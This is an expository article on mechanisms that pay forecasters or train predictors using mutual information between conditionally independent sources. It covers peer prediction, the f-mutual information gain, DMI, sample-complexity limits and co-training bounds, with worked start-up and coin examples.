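# Eliciting expertise by maximizing mutual information between conditionally independent sources

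## Paying for expertise when the answer cannot be checked

Eliciting expertise through mutual information is a way to reward good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Whoever runs the scheme collects two sets of reports on the same cases and rewards the statistical information they share. Economists and computer scientists have designed such rewards to pay human reviewers and forecasters, and machine-learning researchers use them to train predictors on unlabelled data. The method assumes that the two sources are connected only through the truth about each case. If this holds, any information the reports share must come from the truth, so the sources can earn the reward only by knowing something about it.

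*Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) illustrates the problem with an investor who wants to forecast whether a start-up company will succeed. Whether it succeeds is the ground truth, Y. Her two sources of information about Y are the company's features, such as its products and target customers, and survey feedback from a crowd of amateur investors. If she had a long record of similar start-ups and their outcomes, she could score any forecasting method against it. In a young industry, few companies have yet succeeded or failed, and a method fitted to a handful of outcomes will probably pick up coincidences in them.

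Suppose the forecasters are people who want to be paid now. The investor can't use a proper scoring rule, because it needs the outcome, and a start-up may take years to succeed or fail. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters expect their highest score when they report exactly what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Under the logarithmic rule, for instance, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes that a start-up has a 70% chance of success expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70%, and −0.76 from reporting 90%.

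Or suppose there are no people, only a set of candidate predictors for each source. Some make forecasts from features, and others from survey responses. The investor wants to pick the best pair without any labelled cases.

Kong and Schoenebeck observe that these are the same problem, because a payment rule is a measure of performance. If a rule pays most to the pair of forecasters who make the best use of their evidence, and does so without using Y, an engineer can apply it to candidate predictors and keep the pair that scores highest. Conversely, an objective that is maximized by the best predictors can be used to pay human forecasters. Formally, a forecaster's strategy and a predictor are the same object, a map from private evidence to a forecast. However, the engineer controls both predictors and can search for the best pair, whereas each forecaster controls only her own report, so economists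 also ask whether honesty is her best response to an honest partner.

### Why plain agreement fails

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can train them to make uninformative predictions, a problem Kong and Schoenebeck call "naive agreement". Agreement is an obvious thing to reward because two good forecasters of the same company should usually make similar predictions. But two predictors that forecast certain success for every company agree perfectly, and their forecasts contain no information about any company. No pair can score higher, so training on this reward can produce such a pair.

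Rewarding agreement can also fail even when people don't conspire. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller of excellent reputation but still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If her reward depends on matching the next buyer's report, she will hide her bad experience, even though reporting it would have been the most useful.

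*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* describes a familiar example of rewarding agreement, the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish built to collect labels for pictures online. Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same image and type words, and they score once both have typed the same word. They aren't asked to describe the image, but it is all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match. In four months of 2003, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels. The designers worried about constant answers. If a popular website told everyone to type "a" for every image, every pair would match and every label would be worthless. Their main defences were to pair players at random and, if a mass strategy ever appeared, to use recordings of earlier players as partners.

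Those defences do not address the failure in the eBay example. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that plays without seeing the image. Its only input is the list of off-limits words, which are labels from earlier rounds that players may no longer use, and it proposes words that tend to accompany them. Given "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck". Over 205 test games, it matched its human partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of images with at least one off-limits word.

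The humans in those games were responding to the incentives, not cheating. A player who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak" when her partner is far likelier to type "tree" or "green". The game therefore rewarded the part of her knowledge that a machine could have guessed. Robertson and colleagues suggested giving larger rewards for less predictable matches, which is already close in spirit to the reward that the rest of this literature settled on.

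In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) define output agreement as any scheme that pays players according to how close their reports are. They show that it elicits the correct answer according to the players' common knowledge, which is what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. That may be enough for asking whether a photograph has a dog in it, but it is a poor way to buy expertise, which is mostly knowledge that the other person lacks. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism gives participants a strict incentive to be truthful unless the designer knows something about their information or that information has some special structure. Some assumption is therefore needed, and Kong and Schoenebeck assume conditional independence.

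### What two independent sources can share

Two sources are conditionally independent given Y if, once Y is fixed, learning the content of one tells you nothing more about the content of the other. A small table makes this concrete. Let each source be simply favourable or unfavourable. Half of all start-ups succeed, and each source is favourable for 85% of the successes and 45% of the failures. (The three numbers are the ones that Miller and colleagues use for a product and its raters.)

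| | Both favourable | Only the features favourable | Only the survey favourable | Neither favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that succeed | 0.7225 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0.0225 |
| Start-ups that fail | 0.2025 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0.3025 |
| All start-ups | 0.4625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1625 |
| All start-ups, if the sources were unrelated | 0.4225 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.1225 |

The survey is favourable for 85% of successful start-ups and 45% of failed ones, whether or not the features are favourable. So the features don't help anyone who already knows Y to predict the survey. They do help someone who doesn't know Y. Across all start-ups, the survey is favourable for 71% of those with favourable features and 54% of the others. This is only because favourable features are evidence of success, and successful start-ups are more likely to have a favourable survey.

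Mutual information measures how far the pooled probabilities depart from those that unrelated sources would produce. For each combination, divide the actual probability by the product of the separate ones. The result is the pointwise ratio K. Then average the logarithm of K, weighting each combination by how often it occurs:

$$I(X_A;X_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2 K(a,b),\qquad K(a,b)=\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

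Here $X_A$ stands for the features and $X_B$ for the survey, $a$ and $b$ are the values they take (favourable or unfavourable), and $p$ is a probability. In the table, K is 1.09 when both are favourable, 1.33 when neither is, and 0.82 when they differ. Agreement on the rarer verdict has the higher ratio, much as Robertson and colleagues wanted. The average of log K is 0.022 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The two predictors that always forecast success agree with probability 1, and the product of their separate probabilities is also 1, so K is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so the pair that came top under plain agreement now has the lowest possible score.

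The figure of 0.022 bits is tiny because both sources are noisy. Each shares only 0.133 bits with Y.

The reward is hard to game because garbling either variable, by any rule or random scrambling, cannot raise the mutual information between them (the data processing inequality). Suppose whoever handles the survey reports half of the unfavourable results as favourable. The mutual information between the survey and the features then drops from 0.022 bits to under 0.009. A forecaster who rounds or shades her evidence before reporting it will at best earn the same reward.

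The same inequality makes the opening intuition precise. When the sources are independent given Y, the survey is related to the features only through Y. The two sources therefore cannot share more information with each other than either shares with Y, and in the example they share much less.

### Scoring one report against another

Judging a report by a second report, with no answer key, is called peer prediction, after the method that Miller and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2005. In this method, each rater tries a product and reports a good or a bad experience. A central office works out what that report implies about the chance that another rater, the reference rater, will report a good one. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score this forecast against the reference rater's actual report. The rater doesn't have to calculate the probability herself, provided that she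 trusts the office to do it correctly.

Using the numbers in the table, a rater who had a bad experience believes there is a 54% chance that the reference rater had a good one. If she were paid for matching the reference rater's report, she would report "good". Under the logarithmic rule, if she honestly reports "bad", the office forecasts 54%, which matches her belief, and her expected score is −0.69. If she falsely reports "good", the office forecasts 71% and her expected score falls to −0.75. Because the rule is strictly proper, honesty is her unique best reply to an honest reference rater. This remains true if the office multiplies every score by the same positive number or adds a constant, so it can compensate her for her effort and keep her payments positive.

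Averaged over good and bad experiences, the honest rater scores about 0.015 more than someone who never tried the product, for whom the office forecasts the overall rate of 65%. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the difference is 0.022, the same figure as before. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest rater's average gain in score from trying the product equals the mutual information between her experience and the other rater's.

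The central office must know how common each type of product is and how often each type produces a good experience, and the raters must accept those numbers. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, which seems reasonable for films but much less so for a company unlike any before it. A rater who has information beyond her own experience may also want to distort her report, unless the office lets her disclose that information. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments, though they think choosing the reference rater randomly and after a delay would make this harder. Kong and Schoenebeck ask for forecasts of Y instead of raw experiences, and with their payments the office needs to know only the prior probability of each value of Y.

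Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998, is the counterpart in machine learning. Two predictors learn from two views of the same cases, with few labels or none, and each constrains or teaches the other.

Both uses depend on the independence assumption, and the start-up example itself can violate it. Suppose that the features and the survey both reflect the sex of the chief executive, which has no bearing on success. The sources then share something other than Y, and Kong and Schoenebeck concede that no payment of this kind can avoid rewarding it. Each human forecaster needs only one partner whose evidence is independent of hers given Y, so an organiser can try to find one. A developer who wants to train a language model this way can much more easily get a second answer from the same model, or from a model that learned from much the same text. Two such answers may match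 because both are right or because the same training process put the same mistake into both, and the reward would not distinguish between these cases.

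## What is proved about the mutual information reward

Mutual information depends on p(a,b), the probability that signals a and b occur together. The investor cannot estimate this by counting, because a company's features might fill several pages and its survey might contain a hundred written answers, so hardly any combination will occur twice in her records. Kong and Schoenebeck use forecasts of Y instead. If the sources are conditionally independent, two forecasts and the base rate of success are enough to calculate K, however complicated the evidence behind the forecasts.

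### Computing K from two forecasts

Start with the probability that the features are a and the survey is b. The sources are independent once Y is fixed, so this probability is an average over the possible truths:

$$p(a,b)=\sum_y P(y)\,p(a\mid y)\,p(b\mid y)$$

Bayes' rule replaces p(a|y) with P(y|a)p(a)/P(y), and does the same for b. One factor of P(y) cancels, and dividing both sides by p(a)p(b) leaves

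$$K(a,b)=\sum_y\frac{P(y\mid a)\,P(y\mid b)}{P(y)}$$

The terms on the right are all probabilities of Y. P(y) is the prior, or base rate. P(y|a) is the Bayesian posterior, the forecast of someone who has seen a and updates on it correctly. In the earlier start-up table, a favourable signal from either source raises the chance of success from 50% to 65.4%. For two favourable signals, the formula gives (0.654² + 0.346²)/0.5 = 1.09, which matches the K computed directly from the table.

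The sum measures agreement, but it gives less weight to agreement on outcomes that were already likely. If two forecasters are both certain of the same outcome, the sum is 1.05 when that outcome happens 95% of the time and 20 when it happens 5% of the time. If one forecaster repeats the base rate, the sum is 1 whatever her partner reports.

K also helps combine the forecasts. When the investor has both sources for a company, the correct forecast is P(y|a)P(y|b) / (K·P(y)). Two favourable signals that each give a forecast of 65.4% alone give 78% together. So she doesn't have to train a third predictor on the combined evidence.

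### The f-mutual information gain

Kong and Schoenebeck prove their results for a family of measures. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0, and define the f-mutual information of the two sources as

$$MI^f(X_A;X_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,p(b)\,f\big(K(a,b)\big)$$

Setting f(t) = t ln t, which corresponds to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives the mutual information of the previous section, often called Shannon mutual information. Setting f(t) = |t − 1| gives the sum of the absolute differences between the actual probabilities and those that unrelated sources would produce. The data processing inequality holds for every measure in this family.

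This definition still requires the true K. However, a convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines, and that gives a lower bound which requires only a guess at K. Call the guess s. The tangent to f at s has slope f′(s), so

$$f(K)\;\ge\;f'(s)\,K-f^*\big(f'(s)\big)$$

with equality when s = K. Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined as the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t for a given slope u. In the formula it is simply the constant that makes the line touch the curve.

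Now average both sides over unrelated pairs of signals, giving each pair the weight p(a)p(b). The left side becomes the f-mutual information. In the first term on the right, p(a)p(b)K is p(a,b), which is how often the two signals really occur in the same case. Therefore

$$MI^f(X_A;X_B)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{same case}}\big[f'(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{different cases}}\big[f^*(f'(s))\big]$$

The investor can estimate both averages. For the first, she pairs the two forecasts of the same company. For the second, she pairs the features forecast for one company with the survey forecast for another, since the evidence about one company is independent of the evidence about the next. Her guess s is the sum from the K identity, computed from whatever the predictors actually forecast:

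$$s=\sum_y\frac{h_A(y)\,h_B(y)}{P(y)}$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two forecasts. With this guess, the right-hand side of the inequality is the f-mutual information gain. It rewards agreement on the same case and charges for agreement across different cases. In the Shannon version, the reward is 1 + ln s and the charge is s.

Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the bookkeeping with three tasks. Suppose that they are three start-ups, that the features predictor gives them success probabilities of 70%, 10% and 50%, and that the survey predictor gives them 60%, 20% and 40%. With a base rate of 50%, the values of s are:

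| | Survey forecast, company 1 (60%) | Survey forecast, company 2 (20%) | Survey forecast, company 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features forecast, company 1 (70%) | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Features forecast, company 2 (10%) | 0.84 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| Features forecast, company 3 (50%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average of 1 + ln s along the diagonal, which holds the same-company pairs, is 1.156. The average of s in the other six cells is 0.947, so the gain is the difference, 0.21 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Most of the gain comes from company 2, for which both predictors forecast failure. Company 3 contributes nothing, because the features predictor only output the base rate.

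Theorem 4.4 of the paper shows that if the two sources are conditionally independent given Y, the Bayesian posteriors for Y maximize the expected gain, and the maximum equals the f-mutual information of the sources. The proof follows quickly from the tangent bound and the K identity. No predictors can exceed the bound, and the posteriors reach it because they make s equal to K for every pair of signals, which is exactly when the bound is tight. An investor who doesn't know the base rate can treat P(y) as one more quantity to optimize.

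The converse requires further conditions, because any other variable that makes the sources independent yields posteriors with the same gain. Kong and Schoenebeck call a prior (the joint distribution of the sources and Y) well-defined if the posteriors for Y are the only ones, up to a relabelling of the outcomes, that reproduce K for every pair of signals. If the prior is well-defined and f has an invertible derivative, every maximizer is a forecast of Y, possibly with the outcomes relabelled. The derivative is invertible in the Shannon version but not in the version with absolute differences. Kong and Schoenebeck expect priors to be well-defined when the sources can take many values and Y only a few, because the equations then far outnumber the unknowns.

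Theorem 4.4 proves that the expected gain of any predictors is at most the f-mutual information of their inputs, whether or not the two sources are independent. Conditional independence guarantees that forecasts of Y can reach this bound.

Maximum likelihood is an older way to learn from the same data, and Raykar and colleagues used it in 2010 to learn from crowdsourced labels. One model forecasts Y from the features, a second gives the probability of each possible survey result under each value of Y, and the score is how well the two together predict the surveys people returned. For each value of Y, the probabilities of all possible survey results must add up to one. Otherwise, a model that assigns probability 1 to every result gets a perfect score. This constraint is easy to check when a survey has five possible results, but infeasible to check for free text unless the designer assumes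 a simple model of how people answer. In the gain, the penalty for agreement across cases replaces this constraint, and computing it requires only the forecasts.

Theorem 4.4 is about expected values and perfect optimization. It does not bound the computation needed to find the maximizers or the number of companies the investor must have seen. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that the investor's class of candidate predictors is rich enough to contain the posteriors but not so rich that it overfits. They ran no experiments to test whether real classes of predictors meet this assumption.

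### Paying two forecasters

With human forecasters, the investor no longer picks the predictors. Alice is the forecaster who sees the features, and Bob is the one who sees the survey. A payment rule is strictly truthful if honesty is each forecaster's unique best response when the other is honest. It is focal if, in addition, each forecaster earns more when both are honest than under any other pair of strategies, except a consistent relabelling, such as both forecasting failure wherever they expect success. Kong and Schoenebeck make this exception because nobody can tell relabelled reports from honest ones without side information about Y.

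The multi-task common ground mechanism pays both forecasters the gain. It works with as few as two tasks and is focal when the prior is well-defined and stable. Stable means that when one forecaster is honest, only honest forecasts from the other reproduce K. Honest forecasters earn the f-mutual information of their sources on average. This is never negative, so they have no reason to refuse to take part.

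If there is only one company to forecast, the investor can use Kong and Schoenebeck's single-task common ground mechanism, which pays each forecaster ln s.

The proof that honesty is optimal shows how close this scheme is to that of Miller and colleagues. Alice's forecast of Y implies a forecast of Bob's signal. The implied probability of each signal is the average of its chances under the different outcomes, weighted by the probabilities she gives to those outcomes. If Bob is honest, her payment equals the logarithm of the probability that this implied forecast gave to Bob's actual signal, minus the logarithm of that signal's overall frequency. She can't influence the second term. The first is a logarithmic score, so she does best when the implied forecast is correct, and under conditional independence an honest forecast of Y makes it correct. The central office no longer has to know how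 often good and bad companies produce each signal, because Bob's forecast reflects this.

Honesty is strictly best if the prior is stable. Stability generally fails if Y has three possible values and Bob's signal has only two, because Alice can then change her forecast of Y without changing what it implies about Bob's signal.

Kong and Schoenebeck point out that no single-task mechanism can be focal, because the forecasters can agree on an outcome in advance and both pretend to know that it is the truth. With a payment of ln s, this earns them the logarithm of one over the outcome's prior probability, so they earn the most by picking the least likely outcome.

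For example, Y is the result of a fair coin toss, and Alice and Bob each receive a private signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the signals agree, K = (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/0.5 = 1.36. If they disagree, K = (2 × 0.8 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.64. They agree 68% of the time, so honest forecasters earn an average of 0.68 × log₂ 1.36 + 0.32 × log₂ 0.64 = 0.096 bits, or 0.066 nats. The table compares honesty with some other strategies under the Shannon version of the multi-task mechanism.

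| What Alice and Bob report | Average single-task payment (nats) | Average multi-task payment (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 80% to the side their signal shows | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Alice gives 100% to the side her signal shows, Bob is honest | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Both always report 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Both give 100% to the side their signal shows | −∞ | −∞ |
| Both always report 100% heads | 0.693 | −0.307 |

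The last row shows the naive agreement problem again. In the single-task mechanism, two people who ignore their signals and always claim to be certain of heads earn one bit, ten times as much as honest forecasters. This is also an equilibrium, since neither of them gains by changing strategy alone. In the multi-task mechanism, they earn 1 + ln 2 for agreeing about the same toss but lose 2 for agreeing across tosses, for a net loss. Every pair of constant forecasts has a fixed s and earns 1 + ln s − s in this mechanism, which is never above zero.

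The fourth row is a problem in practice because two overconfident forecasters will eventually contradict each other with certainty, which makes s zero and its logarithm minus infinity. An organiser would have to cap the losses or forbid extreme forecasts, and the theorems don't cover either change.

Even this simple example does not satisfy every condition for the focal guarantee. The prior is stable, so honesty is the unique best response to honesty. But the prior is not well-defined, because if Alice always claims certainty in her signal and Bob always reports 68% for his, s is again 1.36 or 0.64, and they earn the same as honest forecasters.

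Both mechanisms require the organiser to know the prior probability of each outcome, which is hard in an industry with no track record. The multi-task mechanism also requires that the tasks look alike before anyone sees the evidence and that each forecaster receives them in a separate random order. If Alice and Bob could see the same numbering, they could forecast heads with certainty on odd tosses and tails with certainty on even ones. They would agree on every toss but on only half of the cross-toss pairs, and over a long series they would earn 0.693 nats per toss. Shuffling removes the shared numbering but not other information that both can see, such as the company's name.

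### Honest reports and accurate reports

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved an earlier honesty result under much weaker assumptions in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They ask reporters for their raw signals, such as "high quality" or "low quality", rather than forecasts, and pay each reporter the f-mutual information between her reports and a partner's. Any way of misreporting garbles what she saw, so by the data processing inequality it cannot raise her payment or her partner's, whatever strategy her partner uses. The theorem holds for any joint distribution of signals and requires neither conditional independence nor a ground truth.

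A reporter who consistently swaps the names of the answers earns the same as an honest one. The 2016 paper shows that every other kind of misreporting strictly lowers the payment when the partner is honest, assuming that no two combinations of signals have the same K. This assumption always fails for two interchangeable raters, because "Alice good, Bob bad" and "Alice bad, Bob good" have the same K. But it is stronger than necessary, since it also fails in the coin example, where every garbling except a consistent swap of heads and tails still lowers the payment.

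The 2016 paper also covers reporters who must work to learn anything, such as students grading each other's essays. It assumes that a reporter who does no work has a signal independent of everyone else's. Under this assumption, a reporter who does no work earns nothing, and a reporter's best choice is either to work fully and report what she found, or to do no work. If her partner is working, she will work as long as the payment is worth more to her than the effort. The assumption excludes cases such as two lazy students who both grade essays by length.

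These results guarantee that reporters pass on what they saw, but not that what they saw is relevant to the question. Two reporters who both see only the same irrelevant coin toss earn a full bit for reporting it honestly. Only conditional independence ties the reward to Y, because a reporter then cannot earn more than the information she has about Y. In the coin example, she earns 0.096 bits and has 0.278 bits of information about Y.

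When an organiser asks for forecasts of Y, the honesty proof also assumes that the sources are independent given Y. If they are not, Alice's honest forecast of Y generally implies the wrong forecast of Bob's signal, and she may get a higher reward by distorting it. Asking for raw signals is therefore safer for honesty, but the organiser then has to estimate the mutual information from the reports alone.

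### Estimating the reward from a few tasks

The 2016 mechanism computes its payments from how often each pair of reports occurs, and its theorem assumes infinitely many questions. With few questions, unrelated reports match or clash by chance, so the mutual information computed from their frequencies is usually above zero. The proof of honesty applies only if the expected payment equals the mutual information, so the organiser needs a payment rule that is an unbiased estimator of it.

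In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed paying for yes-or-no reports according to the agreement on a shared question minus the agreement across different questions. In the coin example, the average payment is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Kong and Schoenebeck show that this average equals half of the f-mutual information with f(t) = |t − 1| if both reporters are honest and right at least half the time. Honesty is then an equilibrium, though it isn't the best reply to every strategy a partner might use.

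Yuqing Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) removes the proviso by using a measure called determinant mutual information (DMI). For yes-or-no reports, the probabilities of the four possible report pairs form a two-by-two table. Its determinant is the product of the two entries where the reports match minus the product of the two where they differ, and DMI is the square of this determinant. DMI is zero if the reports are unrelated. Misreporting multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so it can never raise DMI.

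In the coin example, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. Because the signals are conditionally independent, it factors into 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6. The first factor depends only on the coin, and each of the other two is one reporter's chance of being right minus her chance of being wrong. With a fixed partner, an organiser can therefore rank reporters by how well they track Y without seeing Y. If the signals are dependent given Y, the determinant no longer factors this way.

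To estimate DMI, Kong divides the tasks into two groups, tallies each group's report pairs in a matrix, and multiplies the determinants of the two matrices. Each group needs at least two tasks, so the method needs at least four.

Four tasks is also the minimum for a useful unbiased estimate. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) define a mutual information as any measure that satisfies the data processing inequality and is zero for unrelated reports. They prove that with three tasks or fewer, the only such measure with an unbiased estimator is the one that always equals zero. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no reports, the only other measure with an unbiased estimator is DMI, apart from rescaling.

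The proof for yes-or-no reports is mostly algebra. The probability of any sequence of k report pairs is a product of k entries of the table, so the average payment is a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries. This polynomial must be zero whenever the reports are unrelated, so the determinant must be a factor. The determinant is positive when reports tend to match and negative when they tend to differ, but the measure can never be negative, so the factor must appear twice. A squared determinant has degree four, so at least four tasks are needed. A fifth task allows one more linear factor, but swapping the names of the answers must not change the measure, so this factor has to be constant. For six tasks, Aznag and colleagues construct a second measure, which pays somewhat more than DMI when one answer is more common than the other. Shannon mutual information is not a polynomial in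 the entries, so it cannot be the average payment for any fixed number of tasks.

With four tasks, the best estimator, meaning the one whose payments vary least, is a simple rule with three possible payments. Aznag and colleagues scale DMI so that its maximum is 1. The payment is then 8/3 if both reporters say yes on two tasks and both say no on the other two, or if they disagree on all four tasks and each says yes on two. It is −4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once, and zero otherwise. Honest reporters in the coin example earn 0.13 on average, but they get nothing about 84% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.84, more than six times the mean, so although the incentive is exactly right in expectation, most people would find it hard to notice over a few rounds.

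This minimum of four is consistent with the forecast mechanism needing only two tasks. In that mechanism, forecasters report probabilities for Y, and an organiser who knows the prior and trusts conditional independence can get K directly from those reports. Aznag and colleagues don't assume a known prior or conditional independence, and their reporters give only signals.

Questions with more possible answers need more tasks. Aznag and colleagues report that Kong's follow-up, *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), proves that with n possible answers the minimum is 2n tasks, and that DMI is again the only measure at 2n and 2n + 1. If one reporter has more possible answers than the other, no fixed number of tasks is enough. When there are more than two possible answers, DMI is zero unless the reports are related across all of them. For example,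 reviewers who reliably spot bad papers on a three-point scale, but choose randomly between the top two grades, would earn nothing.

An organiser can use fewer than four tasks by letting the number vary. After three identical report pairs, for example, the four-task payment will be zero whatever the fourth pair is, so she can stop there. Aznag and colleagues also give a rule for a different measure, which is based on a quadratic scoring rule. Their rule needs three tasks on average and rewards any relationship between the reports, including those that DMI misses. But the payment can depend on how long the questioning lasts. A reporter who has given the same answer twice may be able to raise the payment by not giving it a third time, which prolongs the questioning. They also describe a slower rule without this flaw.

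Most of these proofs assume that each reporter applies the same strategy to every task. That is doubtful in peer grading, where a student can read the whole pile before grading and might, for example, force her grades into an even split. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) proves that honesty remains a best response under DMI even when a reporter can use such strategies, provided that the other reporters treat every task alike. If they don't, honesty may no longer be a best response.

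For long answers, there is also a limit on how much mutual information anyone can certify. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (David McAllester and Karl Stratos, 2020) proves that a lower bound computed from N sampled pairs can grow no faster than the logarithm of N, if it must hold with high confidence for every distribution. This is because N pairs without repeats look much the same whether they come from an unlimited supply or from a pool of roughly N² equally likely pairs. In the second case the mutual information is at most 2 log₂ N bits, so a reliable lower bound can't be higher than that. A million pairs could therefore certify at most roughly 40 bits.

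This isn't a problem for yes-or-no questions, since conditionally independent sources can share at most one bit about a binary Y. It matters when the sources are paragraphs of text, which could share hundreds of bits. A developer can still train on an estimate of the mutual information, but she can't prove from a sample of realistic size that the true value is as large as the estimate.

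## What is proved about agreement in co-training

The main theorems about co-training use plain agreement as the reward, which gives a perfect score to two predictors that always output the same constant. The theorems exclude this case by requiring either an initial predictor that is already slightly informative about Y or predictors that vary their answers more than they disagree.

### Passing labels from one view to the other

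Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to pick out the home pages of university courses from other web pages. One view of a page is the words on it, and the other is the words in the links that point to it. Their algorithm starts with 12 labelled pages and a large stock of unlabelled ones, from which it draws a pool of 75. It then repeats four steps:

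1. Train one predictor on page words and another on link words, using every page that has a label so far.
2. Have each predictor label the four pages in the pool about which it is most confident, one as a course page and three as other pages.
3. Add these pages, with their new labels, to the labelled set.
4. Refill the pool with eight random pages from the stock.

Blum and Mitchell ran the algorithm for 30 rounds. It can make progress because a case that is easy to classify in one view may be informative in the other. For example, a link that reads "my advisor" probably points to a professor's page, so the algorithm can use the linked pages to train the other predictor on the words that professors' pages contain.

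Their theory assumes that either view alone would be enough to learn to predict the label, given enough labelled cases. The correct predictors for the two views then always agree, so a learner can rule out any pair that disagrees on an unlabelled case. MIT's lecture *Information Extraction, and Partially Supervised Approaches* (2003) explains that this reduces the number of labelled cases needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate predictors and requiring agreement removes candidates.

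If the views are also conditionally independent, only four pairs of predictors remain. In the start-up example, suppose that either source alone could settle whether a company succeeds. Under independence, any features that occur among successes can occur with any survey that occurs among successes, so two predictors that never disagree must give one answer for all successes. By the same reasoning, they must give one answer for all failures. That leaves the correct pair, its reversal and the two constant pairs, and one labelled success and one labelled failure would be enough to choose between them. Blum and Mitchell call independence somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write the page and the links to it, but they then concede that such a powerful consequence makes the assumption look less plausible.

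Their theorem shows how to find the correct pair in reasonable computing time. It requires a weakly useful predictor on one view, meaning one that flags a non-negligible share of cases and whose flagged cases succeed noticeably more often than average. The predictors on the other view must belong to a class that an algorithm can learn from randomly mislabelled examples. Under these two conditions, accurate predictors can be learned from unlabelled data alone.

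Suppose that half of all start-ups succeed, and that a crude rule based on the features flags 10% of them, of which 60% succeed. The rule then flags 12% of the successes and 8% of the failures. We use these flags as labels to train a predictor on the surveys. They are very poor labels, since they miss 88% of the successes. But under conditional independence, the rule flags 12% of successes and 8% of failures whatever their surveys say. With enough unlabelled companies, a learner can use this difference to tell the surveys of successes from those of failures.

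In general, let p be the share of cases that succeed, c the share that the rule flags, and q the share of flagged cases that succeed. Write α for the share of successes that the rule misses and β for the share of failures that it flags. Then

$$\alpha+\beta = 1-\frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Blum and Mitchell prove that the second predictor is learnable whenever this sum is below 1, and in the example it is 0.96. The proof depends on the mistakes being random with respect to the survey. If the rule mostly flagged one kind of failure, and those companies had similar surveys, the second predictor could learn to recognise that kind of failure instead of success.

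In the proof, the second predictor is trained in a single pass, but the algorithm works in rounds. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, point out that the theorem has no apparent relationship to the algorithm. The theorem also doesn't bound the error in terms of anything the investor can measure.

### Disagreement as a bound on error

Dasgupta and colleagues give such a bound. They still assume conditional independence but don't require either view to determine the label on its own. They motivate the bound with the data processing inequality.

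*Inductive Semi-supervised Learning with Applicability to NLP*, a tutorial by Sarkar and Haffari, states the result for the simplest case, where the answer is yes or no. Let F be the prediction from the features and G the prediction from the survey. F is non-trivial if it gives its rarer answer more often than it disagrees with G. If F is non-trivial, either F or its reversal has an error rate no higher than the rate of disagreement.

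To prove this, consider only the companies with one outcome y. Within this group, G contains no information about F, so G can match F no more often than someone who always guesses F's more common answer. Therefore

$$P(F\neq G\mid Y=y)\;\ge\;\min\big\{P(F=0\mid Y=y),\;P(F=1\mid Y=y)\big\}$$

If F is usually right about both successes and failures, its less common answer in each group is its mistake. Averaging over the groups then shows that F and G disagree at least as often as F is wrong. If F is usually wrong in both groups, the same argument applies to F with its answers reversed. The only other possibility is that F usually gives the same answer in both groups. Averaging then gives the overall frequency of F's other answer, so F and G would disagree at least that often, which non-triviality rules out.

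In the coin example, Alice and Bob are each wrong 20% of the time, so they disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of tosses. The bound therefore guarantees that Alice is wrong at most 32% of the time. It is loose because the disagreements include Bob's mistakes as well as hers, and it would be exact if Bob were never wrong. An organiser who assumes that both have the same error rate e, whichever way the coin lands, can solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 to get e = 20%, or 80% if the labels are reversed.

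Non-triviality is hard to satisfy when one outcome is rare. If two predictors have the same error rate for both outcomes, and that rate is below one half, the condition holds only if the rarer outcome's probability exceeds the error rate. For example, in an industry where 5% of start-ups succeed, the bound can't guarantee the accuracy of two such predictors that are each wrong 10% of the time.

Dasgupta and colleagues' theorem covers any number of possible answers and accounts for sampling error. It requires that, in cases where G gives a particular answer, F gives the same answer more than half the time, by a margin that exceeds the sampling error. Let δ be the share of those cases in which F differs. With unlimited data, F's error rate on cases where that answer is correct, possibly after a relabelling, is at most δ/(1 − 2δ). This bound is 5.6% for a disagreement of 5% but 89% for the coin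 example's 32%, so this version is useful only when the predictors rarely disagree.

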